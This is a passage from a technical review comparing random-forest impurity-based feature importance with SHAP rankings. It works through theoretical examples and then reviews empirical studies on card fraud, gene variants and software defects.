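where the sum runs over the node's rows and μ_child is the average of the new node that a row enters. The bracket is the row's path contribution from this split. Impurity-based importance multiplies each decrease by N/n, where n is the number of in-bag rows in the tree. Adding up all the splits on feature k therefore gives

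importance of k = (1/n) Σ (path contribution of k) × y.

A split's path contributions average to zero over the node's rows, because N_L μ_L + N_R μ_R = Nμ. The average product is therefore a covariance. The identity extends to classification because Gini impurity is the sum of the variances of 0/1 columns, one for each class.

When the outcome is 0 or 1, only rows with an outcome of 1 add to the sum. In the loan example, debt has a path contribution of +0.5 for each of the four defaulters with high debt and −0.33 for the fifth defaulter, for a total of 1.67. Dividing by the ten applicants gives 0.167, which is the impurity-based importance of debt when a single 0/1 column represents default.

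The same multiplication works with Shapley contributions. Loecher multiplied Tree SHAP contributions by the outcome before averaging them, which gives a Shapley counterpart to impurity-based importance. For the loan tree, with marginal removal, the measures are:

| Measure | Debt | Customer number |
|---|---|---|
| Path contribution × outcome (impurity) | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Shapley contribution × outcome | 0.20 | 0.05 |
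| Mean absolute path contribution | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Mean absolute Shapley contribution | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The two measures that use the outcome each add up to 0.25, the outcome's variance. On the *Titanic* data, Loecher found that multiplying by the outcome removed the passenger ID's importance, but only on out-of-bag rows, whose outcomes the trees had not fitted.

Within a single tree, a feature's importance is its mean squared path contribution on the in-bag rows. This is because the decrease at a split equals the average of (μ_child − μ)² over the node's rows. If a row passes several splits on the same feature, the cross terms cancel over the whole sample, because the contributions at each lower split average zero. For the customer number, the squared contributions are 1/36 for five applicants, 25/36 for one and 0 for four, which average 0.083.

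The two rankings differ mainly in that the impurity measure uses squares and the SHAP ranking uses absolute values. As with irrelevant splits, SHAP contributions from different trees can cancel before an analyst takes their absolute values, but the squares in the impurity measure cannot cancel because they are never negative.

### Rare features with large effects

The impurity ranking gives more weight to rare but large effects because it uses squares, as the root mean square did in the roof terrace example. Suppose an outcome is the sum of the effects of two independent yes-or-no features, A and B. A adds 10 and occurs in 1% of cases, while B adds 1 and occurs in half of them. A feature with effect b that occurs in a share p of cases contributes b(1 − p) when present and −bp when absent. Its mean absolute contribution is therefore 2bp(1 − p), and the variance of its contribution is b²p(1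 − p).

| Feature | Effect | Share of cases | Mean absolute contribution | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% | 0.198 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In an ideal forest, each feature's impurity importance equals the variance of its effect. Because the features are independent and don't interact, splitting on one leaves the effect of the other unchanged, so the order in which the tree tests them doesn't change either feature's total decrease in impurity. Impurity gives A 80% of the total importance, while mean absolute contributions give B 72%. The ranking reverses even though the forest fits the outcome perfectly and the contributions contain no error.

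With these frequencies, the two measures disagree when the effect of A is between about 5 and 25 times that of B. Below that range both rank B first, and above it both rank A first. Where they disagree, leaving A out of the model would increase its squared error more, but B affects a typical prediction more, so the more useful ranking depends on the question.

*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) proved a similar result for continuous features. If the outcome is a sum of separate effects plus noise, and the features are independent and uniformly distributed, each feature's impurity-based importance converges to the variance of its effect. Permutation importance converges to twice that variance, so the two measures rank features identically in this case.

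The theorem requires trees that stop growing while their nodes still hold many rows. When trees are fully grown, their impurity-based importances also include the variance of the noise, divided among the features, so Scornet advises against ever using these importances. Fully grown trees are a common default in forest software.

In a linear model with uniform features between 0 and 1, a feature with coefficient α has an ideal impurity-based importance of α²/12 and a mean absolute contribution of |α|/4. Both increase with the size of α, so the two measures rank the features identically, but the features' shares of the total differ. With coefficients of 3 and 1, the shares are 75% and 25% by mean absolute contribution, and 90% and 10% by impurity-based importance.

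How far the order can change depends on the ratio of each feature's root mean square contribution to its mean absolute contribution. This ratio is never below 1. It is 1 for a yes-or-no feature that occurs in half of cases, 1.15 for a linear effect of a uniform feature, 1.25 for a linear effect of a normally distributed one, and 5 for feature A. If no ratio exceeds 1.25 in an additive model with independent features, the rankings can order two features differently only if their mean absolute contributions are within 25% of each other. Larger differences in rank require a feature with unusually concentrated effects, such as a rare diagnosis or an earlier bankruptcy, or dependence or interactions between features.

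### Interactions and the order of splits

Suppose a risk score is 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Each symptom occurs in half of the patients, independently of the other, so the average score is 20. Because the two symptoms play identical roles, a fair measure should rank them equally.

A tree that tests fever first separates patients with an average of 40 from patients with an average of 0, which reduces the variance by 400. It then tests cough among the patients with a fever, separating those with an average of 80 from those with an average of 0. This reduces the variance in that node by 1,600, but the node holds only half of the patients, so the weighted reduction for cough is 800. Cough is therefore twice as important as fever by impurity, while the mean absolute Shapley contribution is 20 for both.

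The table shows the contributions of fever in this tree and in one that tests cough first:

| Patient | Fever tested first | Cough tested first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | +20 | +40 | +30 |
| Fever only | +20 | 0 | +10 |
| Cough only | −20 | −40 | −30 |
| Neither | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| Mean square | 400 | 800 | 500 |

The averages in the last column are exactly the Shapley contributions of fever. A forest with equal numbers of both trees gives each symptom an impurity-based importance of (400 + 800)/2 = 600, so the two symptoms tie again. This importance is larger than the 500 in the table because the forest squares the contributions before averaging over trees.

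Even in the tree that tests fever first, path and Shapley contributions correlate at 0.89 for fever and 0.95 for cough. Strong correlations like those Loecher and Qi found can therefore occur even when an impurity measure gives one of two equal features twice the importance of the other.

Scornet found the same effect for an outcome that is the product of continuous features. With two features, the one the tree splits on second gets more credit, but the advantage is only about 8% of the total importance, compared with a third in the fever-and-cough tree. A tree can split on a continuous feature many times, so the order of the first two splits matters less. Scornet also concluded that a feature's position near the top of a tree is a poor guide to its importance when features interact.

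#### The consistency objection

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used the fever-and-cough tree to argue against impurity-based importance. They compared it with a second model that adds 10 to the score of every patient with a cough. Cough now matters more than before, so the new tree tests it first. This is how the two measures respond:

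| Measure | Model | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity | original | 400 | 800 |
| Impurity | cough adds 10 | 800 | 625 |
| Mean absolute contribution | original | 20 | 20 |
| Mean absolute contribution | cough adds 10 | 20 | 25 |

The impurity-based importance of cough falls from 800 in the first model to 625 in the second, below that of fever, although the second model relies on cough more. Lundberg and colleagues call such a measure inconsistent and conclude that its rankings are unreliable. They found the same fault in path contributions and counts of splits, while permutation importance and mean absolute Shapley contributions rank cough first in the second model.

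The objection is strongest for single trees. If a forest tries one randomly chosen feature at each split, half of its trees test fever first and half test cough first. The importance of cough then rises from 600 in the original model to 825 in the second, while that of fever stays at 600. A forest that tries every feature at each split, as scikit-learn's regression forest does by default, would almost always test cough first in the second model, and adding trees would not correct the ranking.

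Shapley's monotonicity property also applies only to signed contributions. If a change to a model raises a feature's contribution from −5 to −2, its absolute contribution falls from 5 to 2. Mean absolute contributions behave well in this example, but monotonicity does not guarantee that they always will.

### When impurity-based importance is a Shapley value

The averages of 600 and 825 are themselves Shapley values. Sutera and colleagues proved the general result for totally randomised trees, which choose the feature for every split at random. The features must be categorical, each split must create one branch per category, and the trees must be fully grown. With unlimited data and infinitely many trees, impurity-based importance is then the Shapley value of the game

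v(S) = I(Y; S),

where I(Y; S) is the mutual information between the outcome Y and the features in S. It measures how much knowing those features reduces the uncertainty about the outcome, on average over all cases. The uncertainty is the Shannon entropy, which the trees use as their measure of impurity.

The proof matches the two formulas term by term. Along any path in a totally randomised tree, the features appear in random order, like players who arrive one at a time. With p features, the probability that a tree tests exactly the features in a set B, in the categories that a given case has, and then feature i is

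|B|! (p − |B| − 1)! / p!,

which is the Shapley weight. The average decrease in impurity at such nodes is the extra information that feature i adds to B, or v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B). Adding up these decreases gives the Shapley formula.

For regression, variance replaces entropy, and v(S) is the part of the outcome's variance that the features in S explain. In the original fever-and-cough model, each symptom explains 400 alone, and both together explain 1,200. Each symptom's Shapley value is 600, the average of the 400 it explains alone and the 800 it adds when the other is already known.

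#### What changes in an ordinary forest

An ordinary forest usually uses the best of several features at each split, so a slightly weaker feature may never be chosen. Some coalitions drop out of the average and others get the wrong weight, so the importances are no longer Shapley values of this game. With unlimited data, they still add up to the total information, and irrelevant features get zero. But a relevant feature can also get zero, unless it carries information that no combination of the other features provides.

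Symmetry and monotonicity can also fail. Sutera and colleagues give an example with two outcomes and two features, where both features are considered at every split. The first feature is more informative about outcome 1 than about outcome 2, both alone (0.091 against 0.002 bits) and when the second feature is known (0.269 against 0.243 bits). Yet its importance is lower for outcome 1 (0.091) than for outcome 2 (0.243), because the tree for outcome 1 splits on it first, so its importance includes only the information it provides alone. The same happens with cough in the second fever-and-cough tree.

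Real forests also use two-way splits and limited data, which brings back the bias towards features with many values. Sutera and colleagues still see a case for trying several features per split, because this can make importance estimates more precise when data are limited.

#### Two different games

The theorem does not imply that impurity-based importance and Kernel SHAP rank features the same way, because they divide different amounts. Kernel SHAP divides a single prediction, in units of the model's output, and its contributions can be negative. The game in the theorem divides information about the real outcome over the whole population. This information depends on the distribution of the data, not on any fitted model. Learning another feature never reduces it on average, so the game's Shapley values are never negative.

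In the rare-feature example, the two games rank A and B in opposite orders. Totally randomised trees give A a Shapley value of 0.99 and B 0.25, while averaging absolute Shapley contributions to individual predictions gives A 0.198 and B 0.5. The impurity measure is more closely related to SAGE, which also divides up predictive performance. Sutera and colleagues note that the two are identical in theory if SAGE uses conditional removal, a perfect model and an entropy-based loss.

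They also define a local version of the impurity measure, which adds up the changes in impurity along one case's path. For a patient with both symptoms in the fever-first tree, the variance rises from 1,200 at the top to 1,600 among patients with a fever, then falls to 0 after the split on cough. Fever therefore gets −400, even though it raises the predicted score, and cough gets +1,600. The local measure measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty, while a Shapley contribution to the prediction shows which way the feature moves the score. Averaged over all four kinds of patient, the local measure gives the usual 400 for fever and 800 for cough.

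#### How close the measures were in experiments

Sutera and colleagues first tested a problem that meets most of the theorem's conditions. The task is to recognise a digit from the seven segments of an electronic display, each on or off. They grew 1,000 extremely randomised trees, which use random thresholds and no bootstrap samples. When each split used a randomly chosen feature, impurity-based importance and SAGE were nearly identical. As the number of features tried at each split increased, importance shifted from the other segments to the same two in both measures. Mean absolute Tree SHAP contributions shifted similarly under both removal rules.

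The choice of splits limits what agreement between the two rankings can show, because it changes the forest itself, and a correct explanation of the forest reflects that change. The display is also a favourable test because none of its segments is rare. Each is on for four to nine of the ten digits.

Experiments with totally randomised trees on six datasets compared the absolute values of the local impurity measure with those of Tree SHAP contributions for individual cases. The average correlation ranged from 0.88 for images of handwritten digits to 1.00 for the electronic display dataset. In some datasets, roughly 1% to 10% of cases had almost unrelated scores, but the electronic display dataset had no such cases. One possible reason for the differences is that Tree SHAP explained only the probability of the predicted class, while the impurity measure covers all classes. The experiments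 did not include Kernel SHAP.

### Correlated features

When several features carry nearly the same information, a forest divides its splits among them. Both measures then understate the importance of the information each feature carries. Suppose a flat's size raises or lowers its rent by 30 euros, and its distance from the centre raises or lowers it by 15 euros. The two effects are independent, and increases are as common as decreases for each. The data contain several nearly identical columns for size. Each tree uses only one of them, and each column is used in an equal share of the trees.

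| Columns for size | Impurity, each size column | Impurity, distance | Mean absolute contribution, each size column | Mean absolute contribution, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 225 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 300 | 225 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 180 | 225 | 6 | 15 |

Both measures rank size first when a single column represents it, but when five columns do, both rank distance above every size column. Size has twice the effect of distance, so the two rankings agree in the five-column case even though both understate the importance of size.

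The rankings disagree when three columns share the size information. Each column has its full effect of 30 euros in the trees that use it, so its impurity-based importance is a third of 900, or 300. Its contribution is averaged over all the trees, most of which don't use it, so it is only 10 euros, and the square of that is 100. Splitting information among columns therefore lowers a feature's position more in the contribution ranking than in the impurity ranking.

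Correlated features need not share importance equally. Scornet studied an outcome that is the sum of two correlated features with equal coefficients, a third, independent feature and noise. If the correlation is 0.75, a tree that splits first on one of the correlated features gives it an importance of 0.271 and the other only 0.021, because the first split already accounts for most of what the other feature could add. Averaging many trees evens out the importances only if some trees start with each feature. If all the trees start with the same one, the other can end up near the bottom of both rankings.

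Correlation can also increase a group's total importance. In Scornet's model, the two correlated features have a combined importance of 0.292, compared with 0.167 if they were independent, because they tend to move the outcome in the same direction. A tree would split first on the independent feature only if its coefficient were more than twice as large as theirs. If the correlation were negative, or the two coefficients had opposite signs, the combined importance would fall.

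Adding up the impurity-based importances of a correlated group avoids the arbitrary division, because the combined importance is the same for every ideal tree in this model. Scornet proved this more generally for groups that are independent of the remaining features and do not interact with them. For contributions, the analyst should add the group's signed values for each case, then average the absolute totals. If floor area contributes +40 euros to a flat's predicted rent and the number of rooms contributes −30, together they raise the prediction by 10 euros, whereas adding their absolute values would give 70.

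## What comparisons on fitted forests found

Researchers have compared SHAP rankings with forests' own importance rankings in data on gene variants, software files and card payments, but very few have used Kernel SHAP. Only one of the four most relevant studies ran it, and that study did not measure how well the results matched the forest's impurity-based ranking. The evidence on Kernel SHAP is therefore indirect, coming from studies that compare other SHAP estimators with a forest's own ranking and studies that compare Kernel SHAP with those estimators.

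### Which estimators the studies used

*A comparison of methods for interpreting random forest models of genetic association* (Orlenko and Moore, 2021) ranks gene variants in simulated and real data. *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers* (Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies models that predict which files in a software project contain defects. *Feature selection strategies* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is about card fraud. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) tests how noise and correlated features affect explanations of trees and forests.

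| Study | SHAP estimator | Forest's own measure | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlenko and Moore | not named | impurity | how often each method found a feature's true rank |
| Rajbahadur and colleagues | R package vip | out-of-bag permutation | Kendall's tau, top-1 and top-3 overlap |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | Python library SHAP, estimator not named | impurity | none, but both rankings are published |
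| Ayad and colleagues | Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP and a sampling method | impurity, for artificial data only | top-10 overlap between explanation methods |

The two studies that do not name an estimator probably used Tree SHAP, the usual choice for a forest. The vip package normally estimates Shapley values by adding features in randomly sampled orders, rather than by Kernel SHAP's regression.

Recent applied work also tends to use Tree SHAP. *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I* (2026) reports it alongside impurity-based importance and two kinds of permutation importance for forests that predict galaxy sizes. *Wirelessly transmitted subthalamic nucleus signals predict endogenous pain levels in Parkinson's disease* (2025) uses it with impurity-based importance for a forest that predicts pain from brain signals. Tree SHAP is exact and fast for forests,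 so researchers working with forests seldom need Kernel SHAP.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied Kernel SHAP to random forests trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 loan applicants. They either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommends, so sampling error should be small. They compared Kernel SHAP with other explanation methods, such as LIME, but not with the forests' own importances.

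Their interviews with 25 data scientists help in choosing a measure of agreement. All but one thought that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. Most judged disagreement by whether the top features differed (21 people) or came in a different order (18). Sarica, Aracri and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability of random survival forests in predicting conversion risk*, compared a forest's own ranking with permutation and SHAP rankings for 387 patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. They used rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking than Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau do.

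### Whether results for Tree SHAP apply to Kernel SHAP

Ayad and colleagues trained random forests on four public datasets and compared the ten highest-ranked features under several explanation methods. The table compares Kernel SHAP with Tree SHAP. The last column gives the average number of features that two random lists of ten would share, which is 100 divided by the total number of features.

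| Dataset | Features | Shared by both top tens | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 11 | 9 | 9.1 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 10 | 7.7 |
| German credit | 23 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Cervical cancer | 35 | 10 | 2.9 |

The income result is very weak evidence that the two estimators find the same leading features, because any two lists of ten features out of 11 share at least nine. The credit and cancer results are much stronger evidence.

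They agree less well on order and size. For German credit, Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP put seven features in exactly the same positions. On the cancer data, Kernel SHAP's contributions were on average 1.44 away from those of the other methods, while Tree SHAP's were only 0.36 away, although the two had identical top tens. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.)

Ayad and colleagues conclude that the SHAP estimators are similar enough for analysts to choose the faster ones. The 0.97 correlation that Lamens and Bajorath found for forests on molecular data is consistent with this. A Tree SHAP comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to which features Kernel SHAP would rank highly, but it is less reliable for the order of two features with similar contributions, or for strongly dependent features if the study used the path-dependent variant.

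Path contributions were close to Kernel SHAP too. On the heart data, both methods listed the same ten features in the same order. This is consistent with the strong correlations Loecher and Qi found between path contributions and Tree SHAP. It also supports the first step of the argument that the impurity and SHAP rankings should agree.

### Close agreement on card fraud

The card-fraud data contain 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Wang, Liang and colleagues used 29 features, the amount and 28 anonymous ones called V1 to V28. They trained five kinds of tree-based model and published the top 15 features of each, by mean absolute contribution and by the model's own importance. They did not calculate the overlap, but it follows from the lists for the random forest and for the extremely randomised trees:

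| Length of list | Shared, random forest | Shared, extremely randomised trees | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 13 | 7.8 |

The rankings agree strongly on the top features and less on lower-ranked ones. Two random lists of 15 would share about eight features, so an overlap of 11 is only about three more than expected by chance.

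For the random forest, SHAP ranks V14 first and impurity ranks V17 first, though both have V14, V17 and V12 in the top three. The rankings differ more in the middle of the lists. V1 is sixth under SHAP but thirteenth under impurity. V2 is ninth under SHAP and missing from the impurity list, while V9 is seventh under impurity and missing from the SHAP list.

The extremely randomised trees have the same ten leading features under both measures. Spearman's rho for the order of those ten is 0.81, and Kendall's tau is 0.69. V4 moves the most, from fourth under SHAP to eighth under impurity. The random thresholds of these trees may bring the two rankings closer, as the theory for totally randomised trees suggests, but a single dataset is not enough to establish this.

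#### How the anonymous features affect the result

V1 to V28 are principal components, combinations of the original columns built to be uncorrelated with each other. All the features are also continuous, so none has many more possible cuts than the others. Correlated features and unequal numbers of cuts are two common reasons for the rankings to differ, so the same forest trained on the original columns, such as shop type or country, might show less agreement.

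The protection is incomplete. Features that are uncorrelated over all payments can still depend on each other, especially among the few fraudulent ones.

The rarity of fraud makes SHAP and impurity-based importance less likely to agree, because impurity-based importance gives more weight to features with rare but large effects. SHAP may favour V1 and V2 because they slightly shift the predictions for many legitimate payments, although Wang, Liang and colleagues did not test this.

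#### Which ranking chose better features

The researchers mainly wanted to find out which ranking selects better features. They retrained each model on its top 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 features and ran five-fold cross-validation ten times. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes because it rewards finding frauds without many false alarms.

Pooled over the five kinds of model, the models' own importances did significantly better than SHAP, and the article recommends them for large datasets. The support for this recommendation comes from the other models, because the difference was not significant at any list length for either the random forest or the extremely randomised trees. The difference was clearest for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, whose own importances did better than SHAP at every list length up to ten.

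Some of the ties were inevitable because the two models being compared were trained on the same features. Both rankings gave the random forest the same top three features, and gave the extremely randomised trees the same top three and top ten.

They also ranked the features on the whole dataset before cross-validation, so the rankings had already used the test rows. This makes the scores of all the selected models somewhat too optimistic. It may also favour impurity-based importance, which uses the outcomes of those rows directly.

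### Disagreement when gene variants interact

Orlenko and Moore chose data in which features matter mainly through interactions. Their simulation program, HIBACHI, searches for formulas that turn a person's gene variants into a diagnosis, affected or unaffected. It keeps the formulas with the most synergy, which is the information that several variants give together beyond what they give separately. For example, suppose two variants each occur independently in half of people, and a person is affected when exactly one is present. Knowing whether a person has one of the variants doesn't help predict the diagnosis, but knowing about both determines it, so the synergy is one bit.

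Each simulated dataset had five variants and either 1,000 or 10,000 people, of whom 25% or 50% were affected. The program maximised synergy between either two or three variants. For each of the eight combinations of these settings, the researchers generated 100 datasets, trained a random forest on each and ranked the variants in three ways. The table shows how often each method identified the most important variant:

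| People | Affected | Interaction | Permutation | SHAP | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | two-way | 70% | 71% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 50% | two-way | 91% | 82% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 25% | three-way | 80% | 57% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 50% | three-way | 79% | 68% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 25% | two-way | 79% | 73% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | two-way | 83% | 75% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 25% | three-way | 89% | 68% | 42% |
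| 10,000 | 50% | three-way | 86% | 76% | 19% |

In the second row, SHAP ranked the correct variant first in 82 of the 100 datasets and impurity did so in 42, so the two must have ranked different variants first in at least 40. Across all eight settings, this minimum ranges from 19 to 57 datasets.

Overfitting can't easily explain this, because most of the forests classified new people almost perfectly. The bias towards features with many values can't easily explain it either, because every variant has the same three possible values. Ten times as much data did not improve impurity importance, so the problem is systematic.

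#### Worse than guessing

In the two-way datasets, the two interacting variants are far more important than the rest, and impurity nearly always placed both at the top. But it ranked the most important variant first in 36% to 42% of datasets, whereas ordering the pair at random would do so in 50%.

Ordering three interacting variants at random would put the most important one first 33% of the time. When half the people were affected, impurity importance did so only 18% and 19% of the time. These two figures are based on 200 datasets, so chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. Impurity importance must often have ranked the most important variant below one of the others.

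The reason may be the same as in the fever-and-cough tree, where the symptom tested second got more of the credit. If trees tend to split first on the most important variant because it has some effect of its own, impurity importance will be larger for its partners. Orlenko and Moore did not examine the order of splits, so this is a conjecture.

#### How the study defines the true ranks

To find the true ranks, the researchers shuffled one variant at a time, applied the simulation's formula again and counted how many diagnoses changed. This is permutation importance calculated on the formula instead of the forest. Because the forests reproduced the formulas almost perfectly, the two calculations are nearly the same. Permutation importance was therefore almost certain to come first, so its lead over SHAP is weak evidence that it is the better measure.

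The comparison of SHAP with impurity also depends on this choice, though less directly. Both SHAP and the shuffling test measure how much the output changes, whereas impurity measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Impurity might have scored better against a benchmark based on information. The lower limits on disagreement would hold for any benchmark that gave these scores, even a poor one.

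Near-ties are another weakness of this test. In the example where a person is affected if exactly one of two variants is present, shuffling either variant changes half of the diagnoses on average. The two are equally important, so their "true" order depends on how the shuffles turned out, and no method could predict it more than half the time. Permutation scored 91% in one setting, so most pairs were not exactly tied, but Orlenko and Moore report that the effects of the top two were similar in size. A method can therefore score much lower on this test by misjudging differences too small to matter to geneticists.

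The scores for lower ranks are also hard to interpret, because the scoring seems to count variants without an effect as misses. The success rates never exceed the share of datasets in which the variant has an effect. Every method found the fifth variant in only 3% to 5% of the two-way datasets with 1,000 people, but that variant had no effect in more than 90% of those datasets. For three-way interactions among 10,000 people, a quarter of whom were affected, the fourth variant had an effect in 84% of datasets and permutation found it in 84%.

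#### Alzheimer's disease and glaucoma

The study also includes two real datasets, one with seven variants linked to Alzheimer's disease and one with six linked to glaucoma. Earlier analyses had picked these variants because they seemed to interact. In both datasets, permutation, SHAP and impurity importance ranked the same variant first, which also had the largest individual effect. For Alzheimer's disease, this was the well-known risk variant in the APOE gene.

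The rankings then diverged. In the Alzheimer's data, permutation ranked the two variants with the strongest interaction second and third. SHAP put the pair with the second-strongest interaction in those places, and impurity put two variants there that do not interact strongly with each other. In the glaucoma data, the variant involved in the most interactions came second under permutation and SHAP but fourth under impurity. Permutation and impurity ranked the least important glaucoma variants in the same order.

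The Alzheimer's result is not strong evidence for permutation. The six variants other than APOE form three interacting pairs, and to two decimal places all three have a synergy of 0.05 bits, so choosing one pair over another is hardly a mistake. The forests were also weak, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for affected and unaffected people) of 62.6% for Alzheimer's disease and 60% for glaucoma, where guessing scores 50%. A forest that has learned so little about the interactions is unlikely to give a stable order for the variants involved.

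### Agreement on software defects

Rajbahadur and colleagues report strong agreement between SHAP and random forests' own importances, which they measured by out-of-bag permutation. Software packages offer several built-in measures, so a reader could easily mistake this for a result about impurity importance. Three of the 11 earlier random-forest studies in the paper's survey of software research did not say which importance method they had used.

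The data come from 18 software projects with 442 to 23,014 files each. Each file has measurements such as its length and complexity, and a label for whether it contained a defect. The researchers first removed correlated and redundant features, which left 6 to 13 per project. They trained six kinds of model on 100 bootstrap samples of each project and dropped one kind that did not predict well enough. They then combined the 100 sets of importances into a ranking, using a statistical test that gives features the same rank if their importances hardly differ. Near-ties therefore affect this comparison less than they would affect a comparison of exact ranks in single runs.

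For random forests, the median Kendall's tau between the forest's own ranking and the SHAP ranking was above 0.6. The two rankings usually had the same top feature, and the median overlap of their top three features was between 0.5 and 0.75. Overlap here is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, so two lists of three that share two features have an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5.

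The study also compared SHAP with a separate permutation measure that works for any model. The two methods' rankings had a tau of at least 0.5 for every project and every kind of model. Wang, Mao and colleagues found much weaker agreement between Tree SHAP and permutation importance on their employee data. Their boosted-tree model had 52 features, while the defect data had fewer features that were only weakly correlated, which may explain part of the difference.

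The defect study's closest measure to impurity-based importance is the one for single decision trees, which adds up the reduction in prediction error at each feature's splits. Its ranking agreed poorly with SHAP's, with a median tau of at most 0.3, and the two usually ranked different features first. Averaging over a forest might improve the agreement, but this result shows that the strong agreement for random forests is little evidence about impurity-based importance.

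#### Removing interacting features

The researchers suspected that interactions cause the disagreements. They measured interaction with Friedman's H-statistic, which is 0 if a feature's effect adds to the effects of the other features and rises as its effect depends more on the other features. Every project had at least two features with an H of 0.3 or more.

They then simplified each dataset with correlation-based feature selection, which keeps features strongly related to the outcome and weakly related to each other. For random forests, the median top-three overlap rose from between 0.5 and 0.75 to above 0.75. For single trees, the two rankings now usually had the same top feature.

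This does not prove that interactions were the cause. The selection method uses correlations, so it can keep two features that interact strongly. It also shortens the lists, which by itself raises the overlap. Under the study's formula, the average top-three overlap between two random orderings is 0.16 for 12 features and 0.46 for five.

A simulation in the same study tests interactions more directly, using 1,500 rows, five features that affect the outcome and six that do not. In the first version, the five features act separately, with coefficients of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 0.5. All the models' own measures agreed with SHAP and permutation on the top three features. The second version adds the products of each pair of the first three features. SHAP and permutation still agreed with each other, but the models' own measures no longer had any top-three feature in common.

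That result comes from comparing the importance measures of five kinds of model, so it does not show what happens to one forest's ranking. A feature counts as shared only if it appears on all five lists, so one unusual list can reduce the overlap to zero. The size of the effect is also surprising, because the added products account for less than 1% of the variance of the score that determines the outcome. An experiment that compared a forest's impurity-based importance with its SHAP ranking before and after adding the products would be more informative.

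### Correlation and noise in artificial data

Ayad and colleagues used artificial datasets with only two features, which makes it easy to see how each measure reacts. Under one rule, NOT, the outcome depends only on X1. Under the other, XOR, it depends on whether exactly one feature is high, so both matter equally. The researchers varied the correlation between the features and inverted 0%, 25% or 50% of the outcomes. All trees, including those in the forests, had at most two levels of splits.

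Here is the share of impurity-based importance that X1 received under the NOT rule without noise. The rule does not use X2, and each model classified perfectly.

| Correlation between X1 and X2 | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 61% |
| 1 | 100% | 49% |

The single tree can always choose X1, but in a forest X1 is unavailable at some splits, and X2 becomes a better substitute as the correlation between the two rises.

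X2 is useless at zero correlation, so its 16% share there needs another explanation. Rescaling is a likely cause. If each split considers one randomly chosen feature, one tree in eight splits only on X2. Such a tree hardly reduces impurity, but scikit-learn rescales each tree's importances to add up to 1 before averaging, so X2 would receive 100% of that tree's importance. SHAP contributions would not have this problem, because a tree with useless splits makes almost the same prediction for everyone. In a forest of shallow trees, rescaling can therefore make the two measures give different shares even when they rank the features in the same order.

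Split order again affected the importances in single trees fitted to XOR data. A fair measure would give each feature half the importance, but impurity gave X2 between 53% and 60% when the two features were uncorrelated or nearly so and at most a quarter of the outcomes were inverted. Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP and path contributions tended to err in the opposite direction, favouring X1 when averaged over all the XOR datasets.

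Noise can make a ranking meaningless. With half the outcomes inverted, the outcome is random. A single tree trained on such data, with a correlation of 0.1, gave all of its importance to X2, the feature that the NOT rule does not use. Importances add up to 1 however poor the model is, so this problem cannot be detected from the ranking alone. Rajbahadur and colleagues guarded against this by ranking features only for models that predicted reasonably well.

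Ayad and colleagues also scored the explanations against true importances and found path contributions the most sensitive to noise. However, for XOR with noise, their formula sets each feature's true importance to half the share of inverted outcomes, which gives 0.125 at 25% noise and 0.25 at 50%. These values rise as the features become less useful, but they should fall, reaching zero at 50% noise. Distances from them are therefore weak evidence of which method handles noise best.

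### Agreement under different conditions

The table combines results from different kinds of data and forest. The many-valued features come from Loecher's 50-feature simulation, and the last row compares two SHAP estimators. The row for totally randomised trees does not concern a global ranking, because Sutera and colleagues correlated the importance scores for each case.

| Condition | What the study compared | Observed agreement |
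|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, mostly anonymous continuous features; random forest | SHAP (estimator not named) and impurity | 8 of the top 10 and 11 of the top 15, with a different first feature |
| The same features; extremely randomised trees | SHAP (estimator not named) and impurity | 10 of the top 10 and 13 of the top 15 |
| Totally randomised trees on six datasets | Tree SHAP and local impurity importance | correlation of at least 0.75 for more than 80% of cases in every dataset |
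| Two interacting gene variants | SHAP (estimator not named) and impurity | different top variant in at least 30% to 40% of datasets |
| Three interacting gene variants | SHAP (estimator not named) and impurity | different top variant in at least 19% to 57% of datasets |
| One variant with a strong effect of its own, others that interact | SHAP (estimator not named) and impurity | same top variant, different order below it |
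| Irrelevant features with many values | Tree SHAP and impurity | poor: relevant features usually ranked higher under SHAP and lower under impurity |
| 6 to 13 features after removal of correlated ones | SHAP from vip and out-of-bag permutation | median tau above 0.6, usually the same top feature |
| Four public datasets with 11 to 35 features | Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP | same top 10 in three datasets, 9 of 10 in the fourth |

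## What agreement with domain expectations shows

Researchers often accept a feature ranking because it matches what experts in the field expect. In the Alzheimer's data, for example, every measure ranked the well-known APOE variant first. Such a match depends on three conditions:

1. The ranking describes the model correctly.
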